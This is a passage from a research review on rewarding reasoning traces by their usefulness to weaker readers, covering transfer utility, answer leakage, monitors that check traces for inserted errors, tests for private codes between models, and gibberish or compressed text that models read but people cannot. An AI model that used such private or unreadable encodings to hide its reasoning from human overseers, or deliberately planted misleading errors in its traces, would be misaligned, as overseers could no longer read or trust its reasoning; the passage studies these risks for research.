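The teacher that was best at solving problems was the worst at teaching, though only by a small margin. Training on whole problems raised its own accuracy by 3.8 points, but by only 0.5 when it had to continue the student's work, and its student gained nothing. In a variant where the teacher also wrote short passages into the student's attempts, all the scores were higher, and the prepared teacher still led the one trained on whole problems, 47.7 to 45.4. The student in that variant also trained on the inserted passages, which may matter because *PIVOT* (2026) warns that a student can learn to continue from a teacher's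 opening without learning to produce such an opening itself.

Ma and colleagues then used the same teacher with a 0.6B student whose work it had never seen. This student scored 30.8, compared with 29.6 for the best alternative method. The lead was half that of the 1.7B student, so the teacher's preparation partly carried over, but again only within one model family.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, independently developed nearly the same method and found a more severe problem. Their 4B Qwen3 teacher solved 61.0% of problems alone but only 28.9% when it continued from the first half of a weak student's attempt. When it continued from near the end of an attempt, it solved 22.4%, not far above the 12.5% that the student achieved alone. Training on such attempts raised the teacher's accuracy from the halfway point to 49.9%. The teacher's accuracy when working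 alone fell to 54.4%, but its student improved from 31.5% to 35.3%. With a teacher that had extra training on whole problems instead, the student reached only 32.0%.

It isn't clear that either teacher adapted to its particular student. Zhang and colleagues note that they didn't train a teacher on partial solutions from an unrelated model. Practice with any long, flawed text might have worked as well.

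### Explanations written for one student

Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, had earlier tried to tailor explanations to a particular student without any training. They prompted a teacher model with examples of human explanations that had corrected that student's wrong answers. The student then answered a new question after reading the teacher's explanation of it. To avoid explanations that gave away the answer, the researchers mostly used questions whose explanations supply background facts, and they checked samples by hand. For maths problems, the teacher gave only the first step.

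Explanations of this kind raised the accuracy of a 7B LLaMA student by 2.4 points over explanations prompted with random examples. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09), and Saha and colleagues say the effect may be small. Choosing which questions to explain mattered more. When a teacher could explain only a fifth of the questions, a student's accuracy improved by up to 7 points if the teacher picked the ones where it expected to help most. The explanations also helped the LLaMA student on questions the teacher hadn't explained. With a few examples in its prompt, the student scored up to 4 points higher when they included the teacher's explanations than when they didn't.

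One reason for the weak effect may be that student models don't differ much in what helps them. In *Sherpa*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told copies of a model to respond only to certain styles of teaching, such as a step-by-step plan or a comparison of two methods, but the copies still benefited from much the same teaching. The researchers therefore added a separate model that blocks any message from the teacher that doesn't match the student's assigned style or that states the final answer. The teacher sees why a message was blocked and is rewarded by how much the student improves on the problem.

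An 8B Qwen3 teacher trained this way raised a 1.7B student's accuracy from 36% to 69.0%, averaged over seven student types. The student reached 48.6% with the untrained teacher and 52.0% with a teacher trained using only a student that had no preference. On three student types absent from training, accuracy averaged 65.1% with the trained teacher and 47.9% with the untrained one.

These student types are less varied than they sound, since they all use the same 1.7B model. A teacher trained only with students who wanted a plan reached 68.2% overall, almost as high as the teacher trained with varied students, which suggests that planning is generally good teaching for this model. Varied training helped more on the unfamiliar types, where the plan-only teacher scored 59.9%. Some of the improvement may also come from copying, because the check blocks the final answer but not intermediate steps,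 and the student is tested on the same problem with the conversation in view.

Xu and colleagues also asked 96 high school teachers to compare short replies from the trained and untrained models to students who had asked for a particular kind of help. Excluding ties, the teachers preferred the trained model's reply 79.6% of the time, including for two kinds of request that weren't in its training. Some who preferred the untrained model found the trained model's replies overwhelming. The teachers judged how well each reply would teach, but the comparison didn't test whether human students learned from the replies.

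## How much weak models and people gain from existing reasoning traces

Most reasoning models train on correct answers, with no reader involved, so their traces are the baseline for judging what a reader reward adds. Weak readers already gain a lot from these traces. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B continued from the opening of traces by Qwen3-32B, a model about fifty times its size. With as little as 20% of a trace, the small model began to solve problems it had failed alone. Traces from GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that writes quite differently, also helped, though traces seemed to transfer better within a model family.

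### Transfer utility

Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models working on competition maths (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA) and the logic puzzles in American law school admission tests (LSAT). They cut the correct traces after every third sentence and gave each opening to two small readers, Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B. The reader could continue for up to 1,024 tokens and then had to answer. Lee and colleagues used a similar procedure as a reward, but Roytburg and colleagues used it only to measure the models that wrote the traces.

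First-order transfer utility is the reader's average accuracy over all the cuts:

first-order utility = average of p(x) over all positions x

Here p(x) is the share of traces that the reader finishes correctly after seeing the first x%, and x runs from 2% to 100% in steps of 2%. Second-order transfer utility measures how evenly the reader's first successes are spread along the traces. If h(x) is the share of first successes that come at position x, then:

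second-order utility = −(sum of h(x) × log h(x)) / log(number of positions)

It is 1 when first successes are spread evenly over all positions and 0 when they all come at the same one. The table shows both measures for three invented writers, with four problems each and only five positions (20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). Once the reader succeeds on a problem, it also succeeds at every later position.

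| Writer | Positions of first success | Accuracy at the five positions | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains gradually | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 25, 50, 75, 100, 100 | 70% | 86% |
| States the answer at once | 20% for all four | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100% | 0% |
| Leaves the key step to the end | 100% for all four | 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 | 20% | 0% |

The first-order measure ranks the leaked answer highest, as a simple reader reward would. The second-order measure would detect the leak, but it would also give 0% to a writer whose openings were so clear that the reader could finish every problem immediately.

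### Accurate writers and useful writers

Roytburg and colleagues write in their abstract that traces from the "highest-performing and the most efficient models" rank lowest for transfer utility, but their results don't support such a general claim. The table averages their figures over the three tests. The last column leaves out every opening that already contains the answer.

| Writer | Accuracy | Length in tokens | First-order utility | Without stated answers |
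|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 1,462 | 43.0 | 38.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76 | 2,141 | 43.6 | 39.1 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 4,312 | 61.2 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 4,767 | 56.9 | 52.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68 | 3,099 | 43.3 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 3,747 | 47.8 | 45.7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 960 | 41.8 | 40.7 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 5,716 | 60.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 3,372 | 48.0 | 45.3 |
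| Gemma-3-27B | 53 | 696 | 44.0 | 41.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 51 | 3,783 | 52.5 | 50.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 686 | 45.1 | 43.6 |

GPT-OSS-120B is the most accurate writer but ranks 11th for first-order utility. However, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1, which the paper also names as top performers, rank first and third. Gemma-3-12B writes the shortest traces and ranks seventh. Only 3.3 points separate seventh place from twelfth, so the exact order in the lower half means little.

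Across the 36 combinations of writer and test, the rank correlation between first-order utility and accuracy is −0.39, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Allowing for length barely changes it. The reported margin of error is narrow (−0.42 to −0.36), but the team calculated it by resampling traces from the same 12 models. Another 12 models could give quite a different figure, especially as the two most accurate writers are related models from one developer.

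The selection of problems may also have contributed to the negative correlation. According to one passage of the paper, the comparison used only problems that all the large models had solved, but the formula and the trace counts include every problem that each writer had solved. If the formula and counts are right, weaker writers had easier problems on average, and a small reader would more often finish those correctly whatever the trace was like.

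Length correlates more strongly with first-order utility (+0.68) than accuracy does. Part of the reason may be that each trace is cut at a percentage of its length, so readers get more text from longer traces. A fifth of an average OpenReasoning trace is about 1,140 tokens, which is more than an entire average Gemma trace. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPQA with cuts at equal percentages of tokens instead of sentences, but longer traces still gave the reader more text. When they adjusted the scores for length, the new ranking on maths correlated at only 0.41 with the original. Giving each reader the same number of tokens from every writer would show more directly whether long traces are clearer or just contain more.

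A longer trace does not always help the model that writes it. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared traces from ten models and found that, for the same question, shorter ones were more often correct. Failed attempts biased later reasoning, and deleting the failed branches from incorrect traces substantially raised accuracy. Long traces may therefore help a weak reader by including steps that a strong model could skip, but hurt it by including dead ends.

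### Copying the answer or using the steps

The last column of the table shows how much the ranking depends on stated answers. Kimi-K2 falls from first place to sixth, and on GPQA alone from second to ninth. Most other writers move less, and the two rankings correlate at 0.84 on average. In most traces, the answer first appears almost nine-tenths of the way through, so many of the cuts come before it. The control is imperfect because the program that searched the maths traces missed about a quarter of the stated answers in a hand-checked sample.

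Cheng and colleagues split traces from three writers into ten parts and showed longer and longer openings to four weaker readers. To separate copying from reasoning, they compared two conditions. In one, the program closed the reasoning and the reader had to answer at once, while in the other the reader could go on reasoning first.

On AIME problems, when readers had to answer at once, 94.5% of first successes came only after the trace had stated the answer. When readers could continue reasoning before they answered, 88.1% came before that point. The same trace can therefore give a reader either the answer or a start on the problem, depending on whether the reader can reason further.

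The 88.1% probably overstates how much the traces helped, because the readers could solve between 16% and 46% of the AIME problems without any trace. But Cheng and colleagues also examined just the problems that the reader had failed alone, and found 494 openings that led it to solve the problem even though they did not yet contain the answer. About half of these openings offered an approach, such as a useful equation or a way to split the problem into cases. Most of the others supplied partial results. A language model sorted the openings, and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked.

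On other tasks, where the answer appears in the trace is less informative. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of specialist knowledge, 64.4% of first successes came before the trace stated the answer, even when readers had to respond immediately, because they often knew the answer or could guess it. In ZebraLogic puzzles, the answer is a grid of facts, such as who lives in which house. Readers who had to answer immediately had typically seen 82.8% of the grid when they first succeeded, compared with 37.7% for readers who could continue reasoning. A filter that looks only for the complete answer would miss most of this leakage of partial answers.

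Smaller readers may also copy more answers from the traces. Pal and colleagues tested medical calculations with and without stated answers in the traces. A 1.5-billion-parameter reader scored 10% with no reasoning and 39% with full traces from GPT-OSS-20B. Its score fell to 26% when a separate model deleted the answers from the traces, so nearly half of the gain had depended on them. QwQ-32B scored 36% with no reasoning, 42% with full traces and 40% with the answers deleted. The test had only 100 questions, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that copied answers are easier to mistake for clear reasoning when the reader is very weak.

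### Whether the benefit depends on the reader

Roytburg and colleagues' two readers ranked the writers in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.90. Rankings from a third reader, the 7B model OLMo-3, agreed with theirs almost as closely. Rankings from stronger readers, including Llama-3.3-70B, correlated with Phi-3-Mini's at between 0.74 and 0.93. These comparisons amount to a large-scale reader swap, and they show that most of what makes some traces more useful isn't specific to one reader.

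Sharing a model family with the reader still made some difference. When the team replaced Phi-3-Mini with Qwen2.5-14B as the reader, first-order utility on maths rose by 33 points for writers built on Qwen models and by 24 points for the rest. The Qwen writers moved up two places in the ranking on average. On GPQA, they gained under 4 points more than the others. As with Lee and colleagues' Qwen models, this advantage need not come from a private code, and here it arose without any reader reward. Testing a trace on a reader from the writer's own family will therefore somewhat overstate how useful it is to other readers.

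### Traces that help a monitor

Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether traces with high transfer utility are easier to check, by asking small models whether each trace was entirely correct. Some of the wrong traces were genuine mistakes on problems that most of the writers got wrong. For the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted an error into a correct trace and carried it through to the final answer.

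The team measured precision, the share of flagged traces that were wrong, and recall, the share of wrong traces that the monitor flagged. With a Phi model as the monitor on maths, precision was higher on traces from writers with higher first-order utility. The correlation was 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. After adjusting for length, it was 0.84 for inserted errors but only 0.48 for natural ones, and with 11 writers a correlation of 0.48 could be chance.

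For inserted errors, precision was between 86% and 100% for every writer, so the high correlation is based on fairly small differences. Recall on natural errors varied much more. The monitor caught 81% of DeepSeek-R1's mistakes and 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. That gap may be partly due to the kind of mistake, since a more accurate model may make subtler ones.

The monitor also has to be able to do the check. Llama-3.2-1B did worse than chance at detecting inserted maths errors, and it caught fewer of them in traces from writers with higher utility. On the LSAT puzzles, the Phi monitor raised fewer false alarms about inserted errors when the writer had higher utility, but it didn't catch more errors.

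On graduate science, no link with utility remained after adjusting for length. All three monitors scored between 51% and 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. A maths trace can set out a calculation for the reader to repeat, but a model that doesn't know the chemistry may be unable to tell a false statement about a reaction from a true one, however clearly the steps are written.

These are correlations among existing models, and Roytburg and colleagues say they don't establish that raising a writer's transfer utility would make the writer easier to monitor. Training with current reward models, which developers use to grade text, probably wouldn't raise transfer utility by accident. Scores from three of these models had almost no relation to first-order utility on problems that every writer had solved.

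### When wrong reasoning misleads the reader

Roytburg and colleagues also had readers continue from wrong traces, and the readers' accuracy was 33 points lower on average than from correct ones. Writers tend to fail on harder problems, so the wrong traces did not cause all of that drop. Readers also tended to recover more often from the wrong traces of writers whose correct traces were more useful (correlations of 0.64 to 0.81). The team takes this as evidence that readers don't simply copy, since a reader that copied would be more likely to repeat the mistakes of a writer that is easy to follow.

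The choice of problems complicates that argument too. Readers recovered most often from QwQ-32B's wrong maths traces, but QwQ solved only 40% of the maths problems in this experiment, while every other writer solved at least 79%. Many of its failures must have been on problems that other writers solved.

*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) proposes separate tests for a model's ability to recover from another model's misleading steps and its ability to benefit from good ones. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, measured both effects for four writers and seven readers. Each writer solved a question and then, on instruction, rewrote its own solution to contain a subtle but fatal error. The comparison used only questions that all four writers had answered correctly:

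repair rate = share of the reader's own wrong answers that become right with the sound trace

harm rate = share of the reader's own right answers that become wrong with the corrupted trace

Readers given sound traces corrected between 64% and 74% of their errors, depending on the test. Corrupted traces turned 49% of right answers wrong on GSM8K's school maths problems and 28% on multiple-choice science questions. The correction rate depended mostly on the reader. On GSM8K it ranged from 49% to 99% across readers, but only from 67% to 73% across the models that wrote the traces. The share of right answers turned wrong depended more on the writer, ranging from 15% for a 14B version of DeepSeek-R1 to 77% for Phi4-Reasoning. A larger reader wasn't necessarily safer, since corrupted traces misled Llama-3.1-70B more often than the 14B model Phi-4 on all four tests.

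Much of the difference between writers reflects how willing they were to follow the instruction to corrupt their solutions. The DeepSeek model often declined and returned a correct solution. Two people and a model checked corrupted traces, and they judged about a quarter of the traces they agreed on to be incoherent. The prompt also told readers to answer "using the logic provided", so some readers may have been following that instruction rather than being persuaded by the argument.

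The reported 97% match rate and 49% repair rate can't both be right if the test conditions were the same. Falcon3-10B matched the writers' answers on 97% of the 1,319 GSM8K questions, which leaves about 40 mismatches. It had failed 688 of the 833 questions that all four writers answered correctly. Even if all the mismatches were among those 688, it should have corrected about 94% of its errors when given sound traces, not 49%. Perhaps the traces included the final answer in one test but not the other, in which case the 97% mostly measures copying. The general pattern may still hold, but the exact rates deserve little weight.

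Pal and colleagues observed the same kind of harm without asking any model to deceive. They removed explicit answers from each trace and placed it where the reader's own reasoning would go. GPT-OSS-20B scored 45% on the medical questions with no reasoning and 24% with traces from a 1.5B model. A stronger reader did not reliably detect that it was continuing from weaker reasoning. Traces from GPT-OSS-20B raised a 7B reader's score from 18% to 44%.

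### Agreement between models

Pal and colleagues mainly studied whether a trace leads different models to the same answer. Sharing a trace raised agreement among their five models from 25% to 66% on the medical calculations, but only from 54% to 62% on a second task, in which models had to infer an instruction from examples.

Accuracy rose much less than agreement. The five models averaged 29% on the medical questions without reasoning and between 23% and 40% with shared traces, depending on where the trace came from. Some traces lowered accuracy because they led more of the models to agree on wrong answers.

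Training on correct answers can also raise agreement among readers without making the writer's traces more helpful to them. Pal and colleagues trained a 1.5B model this way and gave its traces to the same five readers. Agreement rose from 11% to 39%, but accuracy stayed at about 30%. When they trained a 3B Llama model, agreement and accuracy both rose by about 20 points. A reward based on reader agreement could reinforce either outcome.

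Agreement between readers is still useful in some settings. Cheng and colleagues tested whether it could signal that a writer had reasoned for long enough. On AIME, stopping when two readers first gave the same immediate answer lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points compared with the writer's own result. Requiring four readers to agree at two successive points brought accuracy to within about 1.5 points of the writer's, but by then the readers had seen 74% to 82% of the trace. When readers had to answer immediately, agreement was mostly a sign that the trace had already stated the answer, as it had in 92% of these stable agreements.

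### What people's ratings measure

Pal and colleagues also compared agreement between models with their 15 researchers' ratings of the traces' clarity. The traces came from four sources, two single models and two ensembles. In each ensemble, two models proposed each next sentence and a third chose the one it found least surprising. Sources whose traces produced more agreement tended to get higher ratings. The link with accuracy was weaker.

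Four sources are very few for a correlation. Four items can be ordered in only 24 ways, so even a perfect match between the two rankings would happen by chance one time in 24.

Ratings record impressions, so a reader who follows every sentence of a calculation but doesn't notice that it uses the wrong formula can honestly give it the highest score for clarity. In Kirchner and colleagues' trial, failing to notice the wrong formula would have counted as an error.

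Traces with lower ratings can also be more useful to models. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models to answer questions about overlapping events, such as which job someone held while living in a certain city. The training text was DeepSeek-R1's traces, summaries of those traces, explanations of them, or short, correct program-generated traces. R1's traces produced the most accurate student in three of the four cases. The program's traces were among the least effective.

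One hundred people then rated the texts, 25 for each type. They rated R1's traces about 3.4 out of 5 on aspects of interpretability and the program's traces mostly between 4.6 and 4.9. They also found R1's traces much more demanding to read. Each person saw only five examples from a narrow task, and a student model learning from thousands of traces does something quite different from a person reading one. Still, the result is a reason not to treat improved distillation as a sign that a text is easier for people.

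Asking people to perform a task can expose misunderstandings that ratings would miss. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people could tell how a model had used its own reasoning. They took traces for simple maths problems, removed one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the rewritten sentence meant something different, the removed one had influenced it. Eighty people with university degrees then had to pick the influential sentence from four candidates. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

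In one example, the earlier sentence that mattered to the model's statement "Each sprint is 60 meters" was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Most readers would probably have picked the sentence that restates the problem, since it gives the same distance. Removing that sentence made no difference, perhaps because the figure was also in the question.

The test is strict, and people who fail it may still have followed the arithmetic. A fact that appears twice can be essential to the solution even though removing one copy changes nothing. The result is relevant to a different use of traces, working out what led the model to do something. Levy and colleagues show that a person can understand every sentence of a trace and still be wrong about that.

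### A ladder or a cycle

All these measurements could miss a private code if the writer used it alongside ordinary reasoning. An informal proposal from an online forum is to look for such a code by having every model answer from every model's traces, including its own. If traces contain only what any competent reader can use, better traces should help every reader, and better readers should do better with every trace. If traces carry private information, each model might do best with its own traces. The table gives invented accuracies for two models, A and B.

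| Writer of the trace | Model that answers | Ladder | Private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 80% | 80% |
| A | B | 70% | 55% |
| B | A | 70% | 60% |
| B | B | 60% | 75% |

In the ladder column, B does better with A's traces than with its own. In the last column, both matched pairs beat both mixed pairs, so neither writer is better for everyone. The proposal calls this pattern a cycle.

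Pal and colleagues didn't run this test, but they published the accuracy of every combination of their five models. No two models show the pattern on the medical questions. GPT-OSS-20B and QwQ-32B come close. With stated answers removed, GPT-OSS scored 43% with its own traces and 39% with QwQ's, but QwQ did slightly better with GPT-OSS's traces (40%) than with its own (38%). With 100 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the results could have revealed only a code with a large effect. Also, no one had trained these models in a way that would encourage a code between them.

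A cycle would not prove that a code exists. The advantage that Qwen writers had with a Qwen reader could produce the same pattern if it were a little larger, and that advantage might come entirely from familiar phrasing. Rewording the traces wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because it would weaken both a familiar style and a code based on word choice. The test can also miss a code that several models share, because they would read one another's traces easily and still form a ladder. At least three of the five models in Pal and colleagues' comparison are built on Qwen.

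## Text that works on models but not on people

Switching to a different model as the reader can expose a code that only one model understands, but not a code that many models share. Text that works on many models but not on people is easy to produce. Models from six developers can answer questions from compressed notes that people find hard to use, and gibberish prompts found with one model often work on others. So success with several models doesn't show that a text is clear to people. Rewarding a model when a machine reader succeeds with its text can still help human readers, as it did in one of two image-caption studies that seem at first to contradict each other.

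### Why training a pair together permits any convention

In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) trained a teacher network to convey concepts to a student network by choosing examples. In one task, the concept is a rectangle that only the teacher knows, and the student has to guess its edges from two points. In joint training, both networks adjust together to reduce the student's error. When the networks train in turn instead, the student first learns from random points inside rectangles. It then stops learning, and the teacher learns which examples work best on it.

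The student could find the rectangle from two points whether it was held fixed while the teacher trained or trained jointly with the teacher. The teacher trained with a fixed student gave points near opposite corners, as human teachers tend to do. The jointly trained teacher gave points with no clear relation to the rectangle.

Joint training permits this because the error depends only on the student's final guess. Suppose a teacher has to convey "dog" and "cat" by showing pictures. The table gives the number of correct guesses, out of two, for each of two invented teachers.

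| Teacher | Student that learned with this teacher | Student that learned from ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a dog for "dog" and a cat for "cat" | 2 | 2 |
| Shows a cat for "dog" and a dog for "cat" | 2 | 0 |

The same holds for any number of concepts. Write T(c) for the example the teacher gives for concept c, and S(e) for the student's guess from example e. Let π be any reshuffling of the examples and π⁻¹ its reverse. If the teacher reshuffles its examples and the student undoes the reshuffling before guessing, the guess is unchanged:

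S(π⁻¹(π(T(c)))) = S(T(c))

Every reshuffling gives the same error, so minimizing the error in joint training does not favor the natural pairing. With ten concepts and ten examples, any of the 3,628,800 one-to-one codes would work perfectly.

Chance largely decides which code the pair reaches. Early in training, the teacher might happen to show a cat slightly more often to convey "dog". The student can then reduce its error by guessing "dog" more often when it sees a cat. This makes the cat a better choice for the teacher, which uses it more and strengthens the convention. A fixed student prevents this because it keeps guessing "cat", so the teacher has to adapt to the way the student already interprets examples. In the rectangle task, the fixed student had learned to guess only rectangles that contain every point it has seen, which makes opposite corners the most informative pair.

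In another task, a concept was a set of properties, such as being red. A good pair of examples shares only those properties, like a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one. The teacher with the fixed student chose such pairs 87% of the time, compared with 36% for random examples and 0% for the jointly trained teacher. Milli and colleagues also tried joint training with a student that had already learned from random examples, but the student kept changing during training and the results were no easier to interpret.

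They then tested the fixed student's teacher on people. On the task with properties, 40 people who saw the teacher's examples classified new images correctly 76% of the time, against 71% for 40 people who saw random examples. In a harder task, 60 people had to work out which line lengths belonged to a concept with two typical lengths. They got 18% of the concepts right with the teacher's examples and 8% with random ones. Many people apparently assumed a single typical length between the two examples, whereas the student network had learned to infer two. Even a natural choice of examples may fail with a reader whose assumptions differ from those of the student used in training.

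Nobody showed people the jointly trained examples, so this experiment doesn't measure how much joint training would have hurt their performance. Lazaridou and colleagues compared the two methods more directly by training four of their picture-describing speakers both with a frozen listener and jointly with the listener. Freezing the listener changed people's scores by between a loss of three points and a gain of six. The average gain was about two points, which could be chance with 400 judgements per speaker. The choice of design had a much larger effect, of up to 19 points. However, all four speakers had learned from English captions, and freezing may matter more when the speaker and listener start without a language.

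### Gibberish prompts that transfer

A fixed reader can also respond well to text that means nothing to people. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a small network to write short prompts for a frozen language model. The reward measured how well the model then performed a task, such as judging whether a film review was positive. The best prompts were often gibberish, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", which was for changing the sentiment of a sentence.

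Across seven classification tests, five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for prompts written by people. When the researchers restricted the network to fluent prompts for the sentiment task, the score for preserving the original sentence's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4. The fluent prompts were not clear instructions either; one was "I love my life (". The comparison therefore shows that requiring fluency lowered the score under this method, but it is little evidence of whether requiring clarity would do the same.

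Deng and colleagues also moved two-token prompts among GPT-2 models, which predict the next word, and RoBERTa models, which fill in missing words. The table shows accuracy on film reviews for some of the pairings. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model used to train the prompt | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | distilGPT-2 | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 88.2 | 89.9 | 67.7 | 83.2 | 87.8 |
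| GPT-2 medium | 79.9 | 90.5 | 72.9 | 82.1 | 85.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.0 | 87.8 | 65.5 | 82.5 | 88.1 |

Prompts trained on GPT-2 medium worked better on RoBERTa-large than on GPT-2 medium. On RoBERTa-large, they also beat the human-written prompt, which scored 82.8%. They transferred worst to distilGPT-2, the smallest GPT-2 model. A test that replaced one of the larger models with another as the reader would have given these prompts a good result, although a person could learn nothing from them about the task. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports unintelligible prompts that produce similar behaviour to ordinary ones and transfer between models.

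These prompts are an imperfect comparison for reasoning. A two-token prompt can push a model towards a task it can already do, perhaps by correcting a bias towards one of the labels, but a reasoning trace has to convey information about a particular problem.

### Unreadable text that carries information

More recent work shows that strange text can also convey specific facts. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) shuffled the words of a passage and inserted exclamation marks. Their program then changed the text one token at a time, at each step keeping the version from which two 7B models were most likely to recover the original passage.

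Five other models, including GPT-4o, then answered questions about the unreadable texts. On facts about invented things, which the models could not have known already, they averaged 80% with the unreadable text, compared with 98% with the original and 54% with the shuffled words that the search started from. On simple maths problems, the corresponding scores were 54%, 88% and 27%. The search had therefore made the text more useful even to other models, though much of the meaning was lost when a problem depended on how several facts fitted together.

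"Unreadable" may be too strong a word for some of these strings. For example, the version of a sentence about a rising share price still contains "stock", "20%" and most of the company's name, so a patient person could probably guess some of the answers.

Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, tested people as well as current models. They asked models to compress documents for another model without regard for human readers. Without any training or reader reward, the models wrote dense notes that mixed languages, abbreviations, symbols and emoji.

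For the human test, Gemini 3.1 Pro compressed ten long passages into notes, and university students answered three multiple-choice questions about each passage. The students found the notes harder than the original passages and answered less accurately with them, while Gemini's own accuracy stayed high. Zhu and colleagues then had six models answer 214 questions from one another's notes. The table shows the results for four of the models that wrote notes.

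| Reader | Original text | GPT-5.4's notes | Gemini's notes | Qwen's notes | Kimi's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.4 | 90.2 | 83.2 | 79.4 | 69.6 |
| Gemini | 97.2 | 93.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4 | 92.5 | 83.2 | 75.7 | 70.6 |
| Claude | 94.9 | 94.4 | 84.1 | 80.8 | 76.6 |
| Qwen | 94.4 | 92.5 | 83.6 | 74.3 | 70.1 |
| Kimi | 93.0 | 89.3 | 79.1 | 72.0 | 68.7 |

Qwen and Kimi did much better with GPT-5.4's notes than with their own. In the full results, no two models form a cycle. The notes therefore seem to fall into a single order from worse to better, as clear text would, but the same kind of text made people less accurate.

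The writers are not entirely comparable, because they compressed by different amounts. On another set of documents, GPT-5.4 removed about 75% of the text and Gemini more than 95%. Some of the drop in the human result could come from language, since a student who reads no Chinese loses information that a multilingual model keeps. Some could also come from missing detail, which can't be ruled out because the students had no ordinary summary for comparison. But Gemini answered well from the same notes, so they must have contained most of the information for a reader who could decode them.

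### What a successful swap leaves open

Adding more models to a reader swap helps only to the extent that they misread strange text in different ways. Wang and colleagues' listeners differed in this way because they had learned from different data. But large language models learn from overlapping collections of text, which may give them many of the same habits.

Different models' internal workings may also be too similar for the models to count as independent readers. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, studied 110 pairs of models from five families. They took a direction in one model's internal activity that controls whether it refuses a request, and used a linear map to translate it into another model's. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the translated direction had 54% of the effect of the second model's own refusal direction. Adding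 unlabelled prompts of the relevant kind to the fitting data raised this to 102%. Models that organise information so similarly might also respond alike to gibberish, though Armstrong and colleagues did not test that.

Checking how natural the text looks would catch some of these cases. Llama-3-8B's perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for the model to predict, rose from 9.6 on Zhu and colleagues' original passages to 176.6 on the compressed ones. Such a check is much less useful when the text looks like ordinary English.

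### Two captioning studies with opposite results

*Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022) tested captions from ClipCap, an existing captioning model. The reader was CLIP, a model that matches text with images. It received a caption of one video frame and had to pick that frame out of ten from the same scene. CLIP was right 27.9% of the time with ClipCap's captions and 17.4% with captions written by people. Chance was 10%.

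People, unlike CLIP, did better with the human captions. On a subset of the images, they scored 54.3% with those captions and 12.8% with ClipCap's. CLIP scored 50% with ClipCap's captions on that subset, but only because the researchers had selected the images to produce that score, so 27.9% is the fairer figure for CLIP.

ClipCap's captions were fluent but often wrong. One read "A person holding a water bottle with a dog in it." They still helped CLIP identify the target frame, which it did 48.7% of the time when choosing between the target and its two nearest frames, against 33.3% for guessing. This may be because ClipCap processes images with a CLIP encoder, so an oddity in how CLIP represents a frame could affect the caption and then help CLIP recognise the frame again.

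A year later, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, trained ClipCap on CLIP's success. CLIP stayed frozen and had to find the target among 100 images:

reward = log(e^(match with the target) / sum of e^(match with each of the 100 images))

Here the match is CLIP's score for how well the caption fits an image. After training, people had to pick the target from ten similar images. The table compares their accuracy in the two studies.

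| Captions | Frames from one video scene (2022) | Similar but distinct images (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| ClipCap without reader training | 12.8 | 36.2 |
| ClipCap trained on CLIP's success | not tested | 47.6 |
| Written by people | 54.3 | 42.8 |

Training raised people's accuracy by 11.4 points. The 4.8-point lead over human captions is less certain, because with 500 sets of images it could be due to chance. The human captions were also a weak baseline, since they came from descriptions attached to images on web pages, and one read "digital art selected for the #". In the 2022 study, by contrast, the people writing captions could see the other frames and described what set the target apart.

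Both studies kept CLIP frozen, so freezing the reader doesn't explain their different outcomes. Too much optimisation can't explain the 2022 failure either, because those captions had received no reader training. The starting text did differ, because the 2022 version of ClipCap had learned from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and the 2023 version from the web descriptions. But CLIP's results in 2022 were very similar with other versions of ClipCap.

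The two studies' results most likely differ because of the images they used. Even when ClipCap had no reader training, its captions let people pick the right image out of ten 36.2% of the time in the 2023 study, but only 12.8% in the 2022 study. The 2022 study used near-duplicates, such as successive video frames, which the 2023 study left out. A generic caption may be enough to tell apart photos of two different lakes, but not two frames from a video of the same kitchen.

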